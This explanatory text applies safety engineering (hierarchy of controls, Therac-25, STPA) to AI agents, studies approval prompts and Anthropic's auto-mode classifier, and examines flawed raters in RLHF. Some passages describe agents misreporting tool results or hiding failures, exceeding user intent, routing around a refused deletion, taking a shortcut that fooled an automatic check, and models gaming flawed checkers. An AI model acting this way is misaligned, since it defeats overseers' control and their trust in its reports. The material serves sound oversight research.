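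Safety specialists rank safeguards by how well they work when people make mistakes, and call the ranking the hierarchy of controls. The usual workplace version starts with eliminating the hazard and ends with protective equipment. The table adapts it to systems with an overseer and lists the strongest safeguard first.

| Safeguard | Example from industry | Example for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | A waterworks disinfects with bleach, so it has no tank of chlorine gas that could leak | The agent works on a copy of the data and has no access to the original |
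| Block the action | A factory press cannot close while its safety gate is open | The database rejects every delete command from the agent |
| Limit the damage | Boeing's redesigned MCAS cannot push the nose down too far for pilots to counter | The agent can change at most 100 records an hour |
| Make the action reversible | An electricity company that cuts off the wrong street can reconnect it | Deleted files go to a folder from which people can restore them |
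| Delay the action | A bank vault opens several minutes after someone enters the code | Deletions take effect after 24 hours |
| Warn someone | A lorry beeps when it reverses | A red banner appears before the agent changes live data |
| Rely on attention | A lifeguard watches a pool | A programmer watches the agent's log |

The first three safeguards work even if nobody is watching. Reversal and delay help only if somebody notices the mistake in time, but they can give that person a day to act instead of a second. The order is only a guide, since a backup that nobody has ever tried to restore may be less useful than a good warning.

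*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, describes eliminating a hazard through redesign as the gold standard in the approach of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. But designers can usually combine safeguards. In the earlier example, an overseer who caught 90% of an agent's 100 dangerous actions let 10 through. Suppose the company blocks 60 of the 100, because the agent never needs those commands, and can reverse three-quarters of the rest. Because dangerous actions are now rarer, the overseer may catch only half of the remaining 40 and miss 20. The company can reverse 15 of those, which leaves five that do lasting harm. The system is therefore safer than in the earlier example, even though the overseer is less attentive.

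According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* on its 2026 cyber testing, some outcomes depended on human vigilance rather than a dependable technical barrier.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software and operators for safety and lacked the hardware safeguards of earlier models. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed 11 in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government records.

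The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, using about 100 times the current it used for electron treatment. A filter then weakened the X-rays and spread them evenly. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the powerful beam could hit the patient without passing through the target and filter.

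An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. An interlock blocks an action unless a condition is met, like the switch that stops a washing machine from spinning with its door open. In the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without explaining the figure.

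In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray and quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. Because of a software bug, a fast correction changed the position of the turntable but left the beam on its X-ray settings. The screen still showed that the settings were correct and the beam was ready.

According to Leveson and Turner, when the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed that the patient had received 6 of 202 units of radiation. The machine treated the fault as minor, so the operator could continue by pressing "P" for "proceed", and did. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the second one came. The operator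 could not see or hear this because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months after the overdose. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died from the overdose.

Pressing "P" had become routine. Operators saw frequent faults, most of them unrelated to patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 on some days. The Tyler operator had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. In an earlier accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the operator had pressed "P" four times because the display kept showing that the patient had received no dose. An AECL technician later estimated the actual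 dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

After the Hamilton accident, Canadian regulators asked AECL to make dose-rate faults end the treatment, so that operators could not press "P" to continue. AECL instead reduced the number of times operators could press it from five to three. The accidents in Tyler happened a few months later.

A more careful operator could not have prevented either overdose in Tyler, because the beam injured the patient in less than a second and the screen had given no warning. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "a side issue", which seems right for Tyler. But in Hamilton, each press of the key to resume treatment may have added to the dose. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account, lists both the obscure error message and the machine's failure to shut itself down permanently among the causes.

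The Therac-20 provides unusually good evidence for hardware safeguards because its software had the same bug that killed two Therac-25 patients in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, new students sometimes blew the Therac-20's fuses and tripped its breakers three times a week. A physicist eventually traced the problem to the way they edited the settings. The bug was only a nuisance there because the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

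AECL's final plan for correcting the Therac-25, in July 1987, added several kinds of safeguard.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| The beam cannot turn on if the turntable is between positions | Blocks the action |
| A separate hardware circuit stops the beam after one dangerous pulse | Limits the damage |
| The operator must re-enter all the settings after a dose fault | Prevents the operator from pressing "P" out of habit |
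| Clear messages replace the obscure ones | Improves the warning |
| A sensor shows the turntable's exact position | Gives an attentive operator something useful to check |

Leveson and Turner quote a US Food and Drug Administration official who could not be certain that AECL had found every dangerous software fault, but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if another appeared.

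### Why several safeguards can fail together

The British psychologist James Reason compared layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes appear suddenly, as when an operator presses the wrong key. Others, which Reason called latent conditions, may have existed for years, as with AECL's decision to leave out the interlocks.

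Layers of defence protect much less if one cause can defeat them all, as with two checkers who miss the same failures. Three independent safeguards that each fail in 1 case in 10 will all fail in 1 case in 1,000. If a shared cause also disables all three in 1 case in 100, they will all fail in about 11 cases in 1,000.

A shared power supply can disable a safeguard just when it is needed. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe an airliner with a system to clear smoke from the cabin if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction, the unit that powered the smoke system shut down too. Shared software can have the same effect. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

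Pressure within an organisation can also weaken several safeguards at once. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a hypothetical AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. The company's policies determine what the agent may do, how people review its code and when the monitoring system raises an alert. If managers want faster work and have seen few real problems, they may relax all three. Each change might seem reasonable, but together they could let a dangerous action pass every check.

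The agent itself can become a shared cause of failure if it also writes the tests for its code, because one misunderstanding could produce both a faulty program and a test that accepts it. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not observe a real company, so they could identify ways safeguards might fail together but could not measure how often this happens.

When adding a safeguard, a designer should ask what could disable both it and the existing ones. For example, a backup adds little protection against an agent that can delete both the backup and the original with the same password.

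### Finding hazards with STPA

Leveson and Thomas object that the Swiss cheese model treats an accident as a chain of failures, whereas some accidents happen when every part works as designed. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, had sensors on its legs to detect when it had landed. As the legs unfolded, the sensors gave brief false signals, which was normal. But nobody had told the software's designers to allow for this, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

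Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts using it treat safety as a control problem and examine how each person or machine in control could give an unsafe command. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to the live database that contains its customers' orders. The agent can read records by itself, but a human must approve any command that changes or deletes them.

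The analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people affected consider unacceptable. Here they might include permanently losing customers' orders, revealing private data and being unable to serve customers.

The analyst then identifies hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst-case conditions around it. One hazard is that a delete command can reach the live database when there is no working backup. The analyst reverses this statement to get a safety constraint, which is that no delete command may reach the live database unless there is a working backup. The constraint does not mention the approver, so the company can enforce it in another way.

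Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The approver controls the agent by allowing or refusing its commands and by stopping it. The agent controls the database by running commands. Information returns from the database to the agent and from the agent to the approver.

As the diagram shows, the approver sees the command and the agent's explanation, but may not see the records that the command will delete, and learns the result only afterwards. The explanation may also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can misreport what a tool returned or conceal a failure. The approver may therefore act on an incomplete, outdated or false belief about the database.

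The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation. Leveson and Thomas list four ways control can be unsafe.

| What goes wrong | Example for the approver |
|---|---|
| Does not give a necessary command | Does not stop the agent while it is deleting live orders |
| Gives a command that is unsafe in the situation | Allows a deletion when there is no working backup |
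| Gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | Allows the agent to delete an old table before it has copied all the orders to a new one |
| Continues for too long or stops too soon | Leaves the agent's permission to change orders switched on after the task is finished |

Finally, the analyst works out causal scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen or why a safe one might have no effect. These scenarios need to be more specific than "the approver made a mistake", which does not suggest what to change.

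| Why the deletion goes ahead | Possible change |
|---|---|
| The approver thinks the command will affect a test copy | The screen shows which database the command will affect |
| Last night's backup failed, but the approver does not know | The database rejects deletions unless software has confirmed that a recent backup works |
| The agent wrongly reports that the orders are duplicates | The screen shows a sample of the orders, taken directly from the database |
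| The approver refuses, but the agent deletes the orders with a different command | The database blocks any command that would delete orders, however the agent words it |

Taking away the agent's permission to delete live orders would deal with all four scenarios. If the agent rarely needs to delete anything, this is better than improving the screen.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found and many more. However, they helped to develop STPA, and finding more scenarios does not prove that a system will have fewer accidents. The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards from the same documents. *Unsafe at any AUC* adds that an analysis is valid only for what it includes, and that a very detailed one may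 make people too confident that the system is safe.

### Applications to frontier AI

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to their hypothetical company. One unsafe control action they identified was the safety team stopping the agent only after it had done harm. This could happen even if everyone recognised the danger, because the information might arrive late or the company might require several people to agree first. They question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough for a fast agent. An agent that runs a command every 10 seconds would run 180 commands in that time.

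They also used a related method to look for gaps in AI companies' published safety policies. The policies named someone who could expand the use of a model before an audit was complete, but nobody who could restrict it. Companies may have given someone the power to restrict use internally, but outsiders cannot check.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive rules that software can enforce. In its example, an agent manages a user's calendar and can send emails. The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why. Every tool has worked correctly, but the agent has revealed private medical information.

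Doshi and colleagues propose that software outside the agent check every use of a tool. It would treat each action in one of four ways:

- block it, such as sending private information to someone who should not have it;
- require it, such as notifying everyone whose meeting has moved;
- allow it without asking, such as sending the first notification;
- ask the user, such as when the user may want to share something private.

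They tested the idea on a mathematical model of the agent, using a program that tries every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private information. With them, it found none, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. This is stronger evidence than a test of a few examples, but it applies only to the model. In a real calendar, someone might label a medical appointment as public, and the software would then let the agent share it.

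### Do added safeguards create new accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex, and their problems spread so quickly, that accidents are inevitable. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact in unexpected ways. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model for AI agents, cites Perrow on the danger of interactions and uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe interactions.

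The *STPA Handbook* describes an accident in which a safeguard did harm. Thrust reversers help slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in the air, so designers wrote software that blocked them until the wheels were carrying weight and spinning. One aircraft landed on a very wet runway, where its wheels slid over the water. The software did not detect the landing, so the pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

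Safeguards for AI agents could cause similar problems. If a company makes a full backup before every deletion, the backups might fill the disk and crash the database. They would also create more copies of private data for someone to steal.

Perrow's objection is a good reason to check whether a safeguard prevents more harm than it causes, but it applies to some safeguards more than others. Removing an agent's permission to delete orders adds no new part to the system and removes some possible interactions, whereas a second AI system that judges each command adds a component with its own errors. The objection is therefore another reason for designers to remove hazards where they can, instead of adding devices to control them.

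Designers can also analyse the safeguard itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help find hazards. The analysis treats the model, the software that checks its work and the on-call engineer as controllers, each of which could act unsafely. One hazard was that the tool could email a safety report before anyone had resolved the errors in it. This kind of analysis can find some of the interactions that worry Perrow, but it cannot show that none remain.

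### Do restrictions make agents less useful?

Companies use agents because agents can do many things without help, so every restriction may remove something valuable. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to change the live database can't repair it overnight. Doshi and colleagues accept that their approach may make agents less autonomous and less useful, but they do not measure how much useful work it would prevent.

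People do press for inconvenient safeguards to be removed. Therac-25 operators originally had to enter the treatment details twice, in the treatment room and again at the keyboard. They complained that this took too long, so AECL let them copy the details by pressing the return key. Leveson and Turner cite this as a change that made the machine easier to use but less safe.

Blocking an agent from a few dangerous actions can take less staff time than having a person approve every action. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands a week, 50 of which delete live records. If a person spends 10 seconds approving each command, the work takes almost 28 hours. If the company instead blocks the agent from making the 50 deletions and has an engineer carry them out at 5 minutes each, the work takes just over 4 hours. This saves time only if the other 9,950 commands are safe enough to run without approval,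 which the hazard analysis has to establish.

Making actions reversible can preserve even more of the agent's usefulness. The company could let the agent mark records as deleted, hide them from customers and remove them permanently after 30 days. The agent could then do the whole job itself, and the company would pay mainly for storage. Someone still has to notice a mistaken deletion within 30 days, but a customer who can't find an order may well report it.

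Some actions are hard to undo. A company cannot make a customer forget a confidential email, and it may not recover money that an agent has sent to a fraudster. It can delay such actions, limit their size or ask a person to approve them. If a single mistake would be unacceptable even with these safeguards, the agent should not be able to take the action. Doshi and colleagues similarly conclude that some high-stakes work may not be suitable for agents.

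## What happens when people approve an AI agent's actions one by one?

When designers cannot block a risky action or make it reversible, they often use an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow one action before an AI agent takes it. Coding agents, which write and change software, can show dozens of these prompts a day. Users approve almost all of them, and in a large experiment most people also approved a dangerous one.

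### How a coding agent asks for permission

The most detailed usage data come from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent in manual mode stops before most actions that would edit a file, run a command or use the network. The user sees the proposed action and allows or refuses it. In plan mode, the agent studies the program, writes a plan for the whole job and normally changes no code until the user approves the plan.

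Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of plans. Many also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

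Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after answering many harmless prompts. The 97% figure does not prove this explanation, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if the agent mostly proposed sensible actions.

Developers' own accounts are better evidence. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either, since developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely than others to approve actions this way (70% against 43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted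 for how much they used agents.

Even someone who reads an approval prompt may be unable to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

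Repeated approval is also poor evidence of what users want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If software turned those approvals into a permanent rule, it could give an agent powers that nobody had deliberately granted.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

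Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure how many dangerous commands people stop. The testers worked in a specially built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

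Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 (89%).

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop was much steeper than the usual vigilance decrement, so habit probably contributed. Differences between testers may also explain part of it, if those who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one were the fastest clickers.

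The published results do not include the testers' false alarms. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of prompts in general. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, their sensitivity, $d'$, was only about 0.8, compared with 2.56 for the overseer in the first example. A strict criterion would not explain such low sensitivity, so many testers probably did not read the command or did not understand it.

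### What does a person add to the classifier?

Anthropic also reports that testers blocked 6 commands that the classifier allowed, and that the classifier blocked 800 that testers approved. Subtracting these from the totals gives the number of commands that both blocked and the number that both allowed.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
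| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands. If either the classifier or the tester could have stopped a command, 110 would still have got through.

If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked 13.6% of its 116 misses, or about 16, leaving 100. They blocked fewer than half that number, so the errors were somewhat dependent, and some commands may have looked routine to both. The testers added so little mainly because they missed so many commands. Even with fully independent errors, they would have blocked only ten more.

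Keeping the person would also take a lot of work. Six extra catches in 1,053 dangerous commands is about one in 175. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, people have to answer about 175,000 prompts for each extra catch. At five seconds a prompt, that takes over 240 hours. A company that could lose its customer database might still consider this worthwhile, but it could probably find a better use for the time.

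### How automated approval works

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the classifier as an option in March 2026, and the company began to make it the default in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system sorts actions into three groups:

- **Safe actions.** Reading and searching files cannot change anything, so the agent does this unasked. The user's own narrow rules also still apply, but auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any program.
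- **Reversible edits.** The agent can edit files inside the project without asking, because version control, software that records changes to a project, lets the user inspect and undo them.
- **Everything else.** Other actions, including most commands and anything that uses the network, go to the classifier.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to allow something dangerous.

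When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do more than the user wanted.

| | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
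|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The second stage cuts needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Because there were only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

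By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more information, such as whether the agent was about to send code to a public site and whether a command would discard work not yet saved in version control. It had also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the system with artificial attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 17%, because Apollo designed its attacks to get past the classifier.

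### Does the experiment justify replacing the person?

Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells Claude Code and an agent that works longer without interruption is a more attractive product. This does not make the results wrong. However, Anthropic compared the classifier with typical users, not careful ones, and in March it had written that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

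The testers were also not protecting their own code. Someone who thinks a test environment is disposable has little reason to care if a command wipes it, so people may do better than 13.6% on work that matters to them.

In Anthropic's data on real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in their habits and work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

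The study is also limited because its planted commands were clearly dangerous. That should have helped both the testers and the classifier, which makes the testers' result look worse. But it means the 89% does not apply to actions that are dangerous only because of what the user had in mind.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated checkers of three coding agents on actions of this second kind. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old test files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well, and the checker allows it. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions (54%) that went beyond the intended limits, and the other two products' checkers approved 80% and 93%. In 132 of the 143 cases across the three products, neither the request nor anything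 the agent had read stated the limit that the action broke.

A second checker is valuable when they have separate evidence, and the user who made the request has it because they know whose files they meant. The user can still help catch an error if the approval prompt shows whose files the action would affect and the user reads it.

People can also do much better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones.

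These people had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. There were only 18 prompts, each describing an action in everyday language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, so refusals never became unusual. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which advantage mattered most.

Fewer prompts did not make people stricter in Yan's experiment. Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. They answered 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

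Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure personally. This advice is consistent with its experiment, because someone who checks three such changes a week and knows what could go wrong is in a very different position from a tester on their fiftieth prompt. But the experiment did not measure how many errors such a reviewer catches. A company that relies on one should test this by planting some errors.

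### Why do people reject plans more often than actions?

Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as they reject single actions. Part of the difference arises because users ask for changes to a plan by rejecting it, so many of the rejected plans were probably harmless.

Plans are also easier to judge than individual prompts. A prompt usually shows a raw command on one line, the least informative of the common formats, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do and in what order, so the user can compare it with what they wanted.

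Developers seem to care most about this comparison. In Wu's survey, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Someone approving one command at a time may be unable to see a misunderstanding that is obvious in a plan.

Reading plans is also a better use of time than reading prompts. If reading a plan takes three minutes and 1 plan in 4 would waste an hour, each reading saves an average of 15 minutes, as long as the user spots the bad plans. Reading a prompt takes a few seconds but almost never reveals a problem. A user who mainly wants to save their own time would therefore read the plans and skim the prompts.

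Even a good plan does not guarantee safe actions, because the agent may depart from it or carry it out badly. The first option on Claude Code's approval screen both accepts the plan and switches to auto mode, so the plan may be the last thing a person checks before the work is finished.

One possible remedy is for the agent to ask for approval again when it departs from the plan. These prompts would be less frequent than prompts for every command, and each would give the user new information. In Wu's survey, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much wanted this kind of check, compared with 34% of the others.

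Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should also be able to say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. Someone who refuses a command that deletes a table may object to that command or to deleting any data. An agent that assumes they object only to the command may try to delete the table another way.

### Checking the finished work

Some developers instead let the agent work and then check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The experimenters told participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

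Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Unlike someone who approves prompts without reading them, most of these people did check. The researchers traced how far each check got.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
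| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect without a targeted check. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

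Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks right after one where the code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop may be a coincidence.

Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after learning how their earlier solutions had performed. More of their checks exposed the defect in the second half, although they did not check more often. This suggests feedback may help reviewers, but practice could also explain the gain. The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects, so the results do not show how many errors people miss in large, real programs.

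### Auditing, monitoring and steering

A series of actions that are each harmless can together produce a wrong result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe examples from a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. They distinguish between steering an agent beforehand, monitoring it while it works and auditing its work afterwards.

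In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they audited the agent's steps.

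Auditing every job this way would take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling more than 7,000 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

Monitoring can be quicker if the overseer knows what to look for. In another task, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate as a fly walks. If they did not, something had already gone wrong. But the plot would still look plausible if an agent moved data between two programming languages that number video frames differently, which would shift every label by one frame.

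People who steer an agent have to decide how much to tell it in advance. The laboratory compared short instructions, which gave only the goal and the data, with long ones that also explained the method. The agent did slightly worse with the short instructions, but the long ones cost more to run, and writing them meant doing some of the agent's work for it. These observations come from one laboratory and show how such failures happen but not how often they do.

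Yang's experiment suggests that stating the limits of a job helps, even if the user leaves the method to the agent. The researchers added a sentence to each request saying which items the agent could change, for example only test files belonging to one named person. On the same actions, the three checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with these sentences included, none proposed an action outside the limits. However, the researchers took the limits from the answer key, whereas a user has to think of them unaided and may not realise that a colleague's files are in the same folder.

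## Can AI be trained on human judgements that are sometimes wrong?

Approving one bad action by an AI agent usually affects one job, but rating a bad answer highly can affect the answers that many other people receive if a developer trains a model on that rating. Every rater makes mistakes, but training passes on some kinds of mistakes much more than others.

### How ratings train a model

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe its three stages:

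1. Developers train the model on examples of good answers.
2. Raters compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second AI system that gives each answer a score.
3. Developers adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

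$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more, it is 73%. The reward model can score answers that no person has read, which makes the method affordable, but it also applies the raters' mistakes to those answers.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose raters compare a right answer with a wrong one, and each independently picks the wrong one 30% of the time through a slip. Out of 1,000 ratings, about 700 will favour the right answer, so the reward model learns to score it higher. As with majority voting, independent mistakes matter less as the number of ratings grows.

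Now suppose that the wrong answer is better written and contains a mistake that most people overlook, so 60% of raters prefer it. A thousand ratings will favour it by about 600 to 400, and a million ratings will only train the reward model to prefer it more reliably. The raters' error is systematic, meaning that it recurs on the same kind of question, so asking more people does not remove it.

Even a small systematic error can grow during training. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 20% of ratings come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to prefer a certain style of answer. Two answers that would have split raters evenly now split them 53 to 47, a difference of 0.12 in score. In an idealised model of the third stage, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

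$$e^{\Delta r / \lambda}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the change in the score difference and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. A model that used to give the two answers equally often would then give the favoured one 77% of the time. Nobody has measured whether strain shifts raters' preferences in this way, so the example shows only how a shift would spread.

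Better evidence comes from training in which a computer program scores the answers instead of a person, because researchers can control the program's errors exactly. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 5% to 72% even though the experimenters reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But a different model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

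In theory, random errors multiply the speed of learning by

$$J = 1 - (\text{share of wrong answers accepted}) - (\text{share of right answers rejected})$$

A checker who makes each kind of mistake 10% of the time, like the overseer in the first example, has a $J$ of 0.8, so the model learns at about 80% of the normal speed. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse.

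Systematic errors can do far more damage than this formula suggests. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic. With an accurate checker, the model reached 86% accuracy. With a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with that word and stopped improving at 64%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the accepted word was "python", the model began to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

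The opposite error was much less harmful. When the checker wrongly rejected right answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as usual. Egashira and colleagues also found that a low error rate before training is little reassurance. Training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the model later produced many more of the kind the checker accepted. Human raters are unlikely to accept an answer just because it contains a particular word, but they may reliably prefer answers that are confident or flattering.

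### A valve does not adapt to its inspector

Training selects a model for what its raters accept, so errors that the raters overlook become more common in its output. This is the main way oversight of AI differs from oversight of older machines. If a valve inspector overlooks hairline cracks, the valves do not start to crack that way more often.

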